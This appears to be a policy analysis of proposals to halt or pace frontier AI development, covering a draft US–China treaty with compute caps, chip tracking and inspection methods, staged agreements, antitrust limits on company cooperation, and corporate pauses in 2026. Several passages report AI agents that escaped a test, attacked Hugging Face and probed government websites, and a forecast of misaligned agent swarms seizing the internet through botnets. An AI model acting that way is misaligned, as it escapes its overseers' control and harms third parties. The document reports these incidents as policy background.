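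The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other countries. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the register of chips, maintain the detailed definitions and coordinate inspections. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and they propose sanctions on reluctant ones. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

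### What the parties would ban

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). A developer would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To get permission, the developer would have to show the Technical Body all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to agree in writing. The Technical Body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

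These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, and nobody could recall them all because developers have published many of them. But the draft bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they propose limiting training computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous either, so they chose a cautious limit. A critic can reply that developers have already completed runs of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the proposed limit, without causing a catastrophe. A cap at that level would give up much less. The case for a lower cap depends on how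 quickly developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

### What sixteen chips can do

A ban on large training runs is of little use if people can carry them out in secret, so the draft also limits chips. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, in one place or one network would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few private individuals own more than that, and frontier training takes thousands of chips.

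An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the sixteen-bit number format common in AI. If a training run uses half of that capacity, sixteen chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone with sixteen hidden chips could therefore reach 10²² FLOP, where a run needs permission, in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where runs are forbidden.

In an eight-bit format, the same chips do twice as many operations a second, so the times fall to about one week and two years, the figures Scher and colleagues use. The draft counts every operation in full, whatever its precision, so eight-bit arithmetic would let a developer finish a run sooner but not fit a larger one under the ban's limit. Four-bit training, on chips built for it, could halve the time again, because the draft rates a chip by the number of operations it performs multiplied by the number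 of bits in each.

Better algorithms matter more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The table applies that rate to a model that would need 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Years of further progress | Computation needed | Time on 16 H100s, sixteen-bit | Time on 16 H100s, eight-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 2 years |
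| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | 9 days |

Soon after the fourth year, the model would need less than 10²² FLOP, and anyone could train it without permission. A cap at 5 × 10²⁶ would have the same problem. Its critics are right that such runs have been survivable so far, but at this rate a 500-fold margin would last less than six years.

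### Limits on research

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, limits on training would be a solid start, but the draft also restricts research to make those limits last. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, ways of training across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish those who broke them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

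Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and defend them only as necessary. They think the restrictions are feasible because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. A handful of people with ordinary computers might find the next such idea, perhaps in a branch of AI that needs few chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that small efforts could escape notice.

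The restrictions would not have to work perfectly to be useful. If, for illustration, they slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.3, the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would take more than seventeen years to close instead of four. But a single large discovery could eliminate much of that time at once, possibly without warning.

### Finding the chips

The draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility, so that inspectors can monitor it. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely.

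An appendix estimates which methods would find clusters of different sizes. The table lists the methods it rates as very useful to a country's own authorities, and how long each cluster would take to complete a forbidden run with eight-bit arithmetic.

| H100s in the cluster | Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellites |
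| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Reporting, inspections, interviews, buying up chips, sting operations, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting, buying up chips, sting operations, watching the black market |

Except for the very largest clusters, the authorities would register clusters of each size shortly before they could finish a forbidden run. This schedule, set out in the appendix, conflicts with the treaty text. The treaty's 120-day deadline applies to everything above sixteen H100s, but the authorities would not be expected to register the smallest clusters until the second year. A government could miss the deadline without cheating, and its rivals would find it hard to tell whether it was cheating.

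The largest data centres are easy to find. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about seven megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines, buildings and waste heat. A state could try to disguise a data centre as another facility that uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, but Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all the smelters.

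Smuggled chips are a greater worry. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records may not show where these chips are now. If someone gathered even 100,000 of them in one place, they could complete a forbidden training run in about three hours, though a site that large would be visible. Chips spread over many small sites would be much harder to find but also slower to use. The draft forbids linking small clusters for this purpose, but inspectors would still have to detect any violation.

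New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips use. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's chip industry is growing, so the inspectors would need access there too.

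### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether the chips are running a finished model to answer questions (inference), which is allowed, or training a large new one, which is not. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways of doing this, assuming that a well-resourced state would be trying to cheat. They found that most of the methods still needed years of research. The table draws on their review and on the draft's commentary.

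| Method | What it detects or prevents | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Chips missing from a known site | Keep other chips where inspectors cannot go | Ready, given access |
| Location signals from the chip | Chips that have moved | Extract the chip's secret key and fake the signal | Two to five years for a secure version |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevents efficient large training runs | Find training methods that need less communication | Minor changes to existing technology |
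| Rerunning samples of declared work | False records of what chips did | Leave chips or hours out of the records | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Measuring power use | Work that resembles training | Make training look like something else | Doubtful against a state |
| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip | Differences between declared and actual work | Break the protection unnoticed | Under two years to design and test one version, then fitting |
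| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and forbidden research | Use a small, loyal team | Ready, with legal protection |

Limiting the connection speed between groups of chips is among the most promising ways to prevent large training runs while still allowing inference. In large-scale training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, while inference on text mostly sends words in and out. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow very little data in or out of the group. The chips could then still serve customers but could not join efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but would not need access to the code. The method would become less effective if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

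Inspectors could catch a forbidden run that used only a tiny share of a site's computing by rerunning a random sample of its recorded work. A forbidden run takes about 11,700 chip-days, or 0.03% of what a site with 100,000 H100s can do in a year. Suppose the operator split the run into pieces of one chip-day and recorded each as innocent work. An inspector who reran one chip-day in every thousand, chosen at random, would expect to find about twelve false entries and would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing them all. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false entry and that the records cover every chip. The operator would therefore do better to report some chips as broken, so the draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

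The work to be rerun may contain trade or military secrets, so both sides would need a computer they trusted not to leak them, and no such computer exists yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes sceptics of a slowdown as arguing more generally that countries would refuse any inspection that exposed their secrets, and that the tools to protect those secrets are not ready.

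AI Frontiers replies that a slowdown does not need those tools. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies, with physical access to the sites and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that access can often take the place of technology. This convincingly answers the claim that verification is impossible today, but it makes verification harder politically, because each side would learn much of what the other knows about building AI. If the agreement then collapsed, the weaker side would be closer behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closer race leads developers to take fewer safety precautions.

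The draft also depends on existing models contributing little to AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models then available were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. Models have improved since then. If the models in use when a halt begins can do a large share of AI research, inspectors will have to monitor what people ask them to do, and according to the draft's commentary, nobody knows how difficult that would be.

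### Sites that inspectors cannot enter

Inspecting known companies would not reveal a secret military project. In a discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that inspectors cannot visit a classified site they do not know about, and that security agencies would resist giving up control. The reply was that chip tracking could keep large numbers of chips out of such sites, and that other countries could punish a government that refused to admit inspectors. The argument for chip tracking is sound for new chips but weaker for those already sold or smuggled.

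The draft would also give people who report violations secure ways to do so, legal protection, and asylum abroad for themselves and their families. A government could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and anyone who left it in the meantime might be searched. Each country could face at most twenty such inspections a year.

However, the Executive Council has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat, are its first members, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. A government that suspected cheating would still have its own satellites and spies, as well as the Technical Body's data and inspectors at declared sites. It could also treat a veto as a sign of guilt, though an innocent government might veto an inspection to keep foreigners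 out of a military base.

Compliance could also erode without anyone deciding to cheat. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum essay on how a treaty might fail in China, points out that Chinese regulators are not independent. They might follow the treaty at first, then gradually bend or sidestep its requirements under pressure from AI laboratories and local officials. Foreign inspectors at declared sites would help, since their approval of a training run would not depend on the local regulator. The inspectors would do less to protect the research limits, which each country enforces mainly through its own agency.

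### Enforcement against outsiders and defectors

The draft is designed first to make staying out unattractive. Parties could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties would use diplomacy and sanctions, and as a last resort "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single party could take such action on credible evidence without waiting for the Council, which would review it afterwards. That party would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop.

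Parties promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but the target might well be a country that never signed and so made no such promise. If that country had nuclear weapons, a strike would carry the same danger as under mutual assured AI malfunction, the deterrence scheme that relies on threats of sabotage. The draft improves on that scheme by setting out in writing what would provoke an attack and giving countries a peaceful way to show that they are not doing it, but its final threat is no more credible.

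The agreement would be deliberately hard to leave. A country could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it could still face Protective Actions. A government that wanted to race would have little reason to follow this procedure rather than keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

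### How the halt would end

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers have a record of several years' success and broadly agree on methods that work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They admit the details are debatable, and it's hard to see how anyone could settle a dispute about whether the conditions had been met.

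Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for a cap on training that governments would raise in steps. In Finke's order of importance, a condition for raising the cap should accurately track whether AI has become safe to develop, leave states enough freedom that they do not break the agreement, be easy for everyone to check, and preferably have worked in past treaties. He rates several possible conditions as follows.

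| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom of states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| The world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

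The most accurate condition for ending the halt, that the world is prepared, is also one of the hardest to write down. A council of experts could judge whether it had been met, but the council might care about different risks from the governments it advised. Governments could instead set a test, such as requiring that paid attackers fail to make an AI system produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that withstood attackers fairly well over 3,000 hours of testing. When its makers opened the test to the public, several people defeated it on all ten test cases within five days. Developers with money at stake would also try to pass any test without making their systems safer, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause AI incidents on purpose.

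Finke therefore recommends that governments agree on the limits first and decide later how to relax them. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

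Finke's agreement lapses unless the parties renew it, so a country that wants to resume development can refuse to extend it. Under the draft, the limits stay until the Executive Council agrees to change them, so a country that wants to continue the halt can refuse to relax them. A country that wants to resume development could then only withdraw and surrender its chips. Governments would sign Finke's version more readily, but developers could spend the fifth year preparing to race as soon as it expired. The draft would offer more protection if it survived, but it would also give a frustrated government more reason to break it.

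The notice periods for withdrawal also address different risks. Finke worries that an outsider might suddenly catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a country that had to wait longer to leave could fall behind. He would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues worry more about the country that leaves, and they want a year to disarm it. Whether four or twelve months' notice is better therefore depends on how well the parties can keep chips from outsiders.

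### A joint project or shared control instead

A joint global project would let development continue under common control. According to Finke, it would remove the competition that makes developers hurry, let governments decide together how much effort to put into safety, and allow safety researchers to keep studying more capable systems.

A joint project would need nearly everything that a halt needs. Its members would have to stop outsiders from competing with it and make sure that no member was running a secret project of its own. The project might become more powerful than any of its members, and Finke thinks few states would want to create such a thing. A small group of friendly countries could set one up more easily than the United Nations could, but it would be less legitimate and might leave out China, in which case the race would go on. Scher and colleagues point out that an international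 body would not know how to align a superintelligence any better than a company does. They would therefore turn to a joint project near the end of a halt, when the safety problems looked solvable.

Another possibility is to share control over computing power without sharing the research. An international organisation would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few monitored facilities. Either the organisation or individual states could stop dangerous work there through a graduated series of measures. Countries would give up less than under a halt, because they could continue to develop AI until somebody objected. But somebody would have to recognise the danger in time, whereas the halt relies on a numerical limit that everyone knows in advance. A state could also claim to see danger in order to hold back a rival. The halt has a milder form of this problem, since either inspector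 can refuse a medium-sized training run.

The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a much simpler approach, in which the United States and China agree to limit how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. It argues that AI systems that improve themselves would need huge additions of capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. Satellites could do most of the work of checking compliance. However, existing data centres could continue to train larger models, and better chips and algorithms would get more out of every gigawatt. The deal would therefore be a form of pacing, and probably a short-lived one.

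A halt would also become harder to distinguish from pacing over time. If the Executive Council began to approve larger training runs because developers had produced good evidence of safety, the halt would have become slow, supervised development. The lasting disagreement is about how good the evidence has to be and whether researchers can produce it without first building more capable systems.

### Lost benefits, concentrated power and political will

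Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' technological lead and hurt industry and financial markets. Their main reply is that people could keep today's models and that specialised AI for medicine or transport could still improve. That would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general systems. They also concede that a pause of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take. They argue that governments could always end it sooner, but this argument is weaker because their draft makes the agreement hard to end.

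They answer the fear of authoritarian government by comparing the halt with the present course. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Registers of chips and interviews with researchers look mild next to that. But the comparison only persuades people who think superintelligence is likely and controllable. Someone who doubts either would compare the halt with life today, and see two governments acquiring the power to decide what computation the rest of the world may do. Other parties could propose amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Narrow legal powers and more members on the Council would help, though each new member would add a veto.

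The most immediate objection is that governments do not want such an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept this, and believe that leaders would act if they understood the risk. They sketch a gradual route in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they start to track chips.
2. They tell each other about their most important AI systems in confidence every year, and give notice of very large training runs.
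3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the halt to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages would be useful even to governments that never intended to go further, because they reduce the risk of misunderstanding and require little of them. They would also give each side a better idea of where the other's chips are, which it would need before trusting a halt. In the fourth stage, governments would have to give up something they want. Practice at sharing information might make them more confident that a rival would keep its word, but it would not by itself convince them that superintelligence is dangerous.

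## What cooperation among AI companies requires and how far it has gone

The companies that build the most capable AI models could slow down without waiting for a treaty. A company could promise to slow down on its own, or only if its rivals did the same. Several companies could agree on a common speed limit, let outsiders check their work, or merge their projects. These arrangements differ in how much a company gives up and whether they restrain anyone else.

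### Promises to slow down

A unilateral pledge is the easiest arrangement to make and to abandon. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, applies the economic rule that a signal is credible if sending it and imitating it both require sacrifice. A company that opens its training process to outsiders gives up money, secrecy and some freedom to manage, so an insincere company would hesitate to copy it. A statement of concern requires almost no sacrifice. But even a pledge that does require sacrifice leaves rivals free to carry on, and the further they pull ahead, the more reason the company has to drop the pledge.

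A company could instead promise to slow down only if the others do. This mainly reduces exposure, one of the five factors that Askell and colleagues listed, because the company never slows down alone. Such a promise is most useful in a stag hunt. But if every company waits for the others, nobody starts, so they need a common starting date and a way to see who has kept to it. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly proposed that well-resourced laboratories in several countries suspend work together, with verification, rather than one laboratory stopping alone. Verification matters even more in a prisoner's dilemma.

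### A common speed limit

Companies that agree to limit how fast they develop AI need something to measure. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, mentions limits on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it met agreed alignment standards before going further.

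Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but better algorithms get more out of the same amount every year. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 the company published how its own models' perplexity had improved and asked others to do the same. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model learns to do in later training.

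When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. UA.News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend it.

A waiting period limits how fast AI can improve itself. If every model had to help build its successor, and the rest of the work took no time, the number of generations in a year could not exceed 365 divided by the waiting period in days. The last column of the table is based on a different assumption, that a successor takes 120 days to develop, starting on the day the newest model is ready.

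| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Days the newest model could work on its successor |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 106 of 120 |
| 60 days | 6 | 60 of 120 |
| 90 days | 4 | 30 of 120 |

The rule would have little effect while people did most of the research and a large effect if AI took it over, as intended. But it would not slow research that relied on older models. A developer might also avoid it by making a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. Nobody could check compliance from a distance. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that an observer outside a data centre cannot tell whether it is training the next model or answering questions about recipes.

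### Outside evaluators

Someone therefore has to inspect the companies from the inside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer host a team of outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, with access much like an employee's. They would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

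An evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping its promises without telling rivals how capable its models were, a combination that Armstrong and colleagues' model supports. A company can also give evaluators access without making any agreement with its competitors, as Holland & Knight note.

The evaluators have had less access than the companies promised. Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work at Anthropic, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given them everything an employee would see, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. These limits most weaken the evaluators' most important work, which is examining how companies make models more capable, because those methods are among the companies' valuable secrets.

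The evaluators' independence is also in question. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with such a contract has a reason not to upset its client, whereas a bank supervisor answers to the state. Even an independent evaluator can only report what it finds, and a company can ignore the report unless a regulator, a customer or a rival acts on it.

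### One project instead of several

The most complete form of cooperation would be for rivals to merge their efforts. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known promise of this kind. OpenAI pledged that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

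Such a promise makes losing the race less bad, which should make everyone less reckless. But it bound only OpenAI, and it let the company judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI was beginning to speed up AI research, yet they were still releasing competing models that autumn. The clause may still have some force, but it has not led OpenAI to stop competing with its main rival.

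### Competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal regardless of their effects. Courts judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. An agreement to slow down AI development could count as a limit on output, and a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

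Much therefore depends on exactly what the companies agree to do. The table is based on Holland & Knight and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| What the companies do | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|
| Each lets in evaluators on its own | No agreement between competitors |
| They share technical warnings about threats and flaws | Probably lawful if they leave out prices, output and business plans |
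| They fund safety research together but set their own timetables | Easier to defend, with partial protection from statute |
| They agree on tests that a model must pass before they go further | Uncertain |
| They agree to slow down or to limit training | Possibly illegal, whatever the motive |
| They obey a law that slows everyone down | No agreement between competitors |

More ambitious cooperation thus carries more legal risk, unless a government orders it. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who suspects that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption are trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request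 a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Several current and former officials say no antitrust exemption is needed. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law does not forbid genuine collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026).

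These are good answers for shared research and warnings, but they do not settle whether competitors may agree to slow down. Woodward referred to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks, but according to Mondaq's analysis, this precedent does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a slowdown would need special protection.

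The officials' suspicion has a respectable economic basis. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company that has already accepted a burden gains an advantage if the state imposes it on competitors who find it harder to bear. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, is less convinced. He argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is taking place in public.

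A company can want protection from competitors and also be right about the danger, so its motive does not settle whether a limit would make anyone safer. The kind of limit matters more, because audits and paperwork burden small companies most, while a cap on the largest training runs would mainly restrain the leading companies that are asking for it. Critics therefore have a stronger case against audits for every company than against a cap that applies only to the largest training runs.

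### Investors and rivals abroad

A company that slows down also has to answer to its shareholders. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history according to UA.News. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Holland & Knight nevertheless include directors' duties and private lawsuits among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. Altman has suggested that OpenAI might delay its own offering to concentrate on safety, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. New shareholders' money can pay for safety work, but they may be less patient than the founders.

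A delay hurts a company more when its rivals are close behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay would use up half of a company's lead over its nearest American rival, but only between about a tenth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models. The main obstacle to a short delay is therefore competition among American companies, and an agreement or law covering only them would remove much of it.

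However, Amodei hopes for more than six weeks. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but that is at least as long as the lead he describes. He would therefore restrict China's access to chips and make models harder to steal or copy, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If AI Futures Project is right that an American slowdown would slow China too, the lead would also shrink by less than the length of the slowdown.

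The New Indian Express argues that there is a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. It applies Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a trailing state stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Export controls may provide time, but they do not persuade China to use it in the same way. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

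### Promises and pauses before September 2026

A company's promise or pause is strong evidence of cooperation if it involves a real sacrifice and its terms also bind the company's rivals. If it meets only one of these conditions, it may still be useful, but it is weak evidence that companies can achieve anything like extreme cooperation.

Anthropic once pledged, in its policy on scaling up its models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge could have been very costly, and it was hard to keep because it didn't bind other companies. The new policy is more realistic about competition, but it makes a pause least likely in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

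In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories by the end of the month. They asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

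In their personal comments, the signatories gave different reasons for wanting such tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that humanity must slow down to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted it to become common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and hoped that laboratories would start designing the mechanisms before the government did. Edward Hughes of Inherent wanted time to understand how AI would change society. Laura Weidinger of Google argued that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Gao would presumably want to use the tools as soon as they existed, while others might never think it was time to use them.

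Signing required little of these people and did not commit their employers to anything. Still, a developer in a stag hunt needs to know that its rivals would also prefer to slow down, and the signatures identified senior people at those rivals who at least wanted the option to do so.

The pauses that summer more clearly delayed the companies' own work. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI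 had again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

The companies gave up research time in a race where leads last only months. But each company was responding to failures in its own systems, set its own terms, and could resume when it chose. By late November, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. The pauses are good evidence that companies will stop for a few weeks when they have visibly lost control of something, but poor evidence that they would stop before that happens, or for years.

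### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test in which the agents escaped.

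Amodei also answers the objection that slowing down would leave safety researchers with nothing to study. He thinks that was true in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, but argues that researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models. This is a good argument for pacing, under which companies would keep building better models, but it supports a halt only if researchers can learn most of what they need to know from today's models.

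His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

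For the third step, Amodei describes four levels of international agreement. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would require very little of a state that had no wish to make them. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the highest is a full pause. Only the upper levels would amount to extreme cooperation, and they also need the most verification.

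In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The request is fair because a universal and verified pause would remove Amodei's first reason but not the other two. If he would still reject a pause for those two reasons, he disagrees with advocates of a halt about how risky AI is as well as about what governments can achieve.

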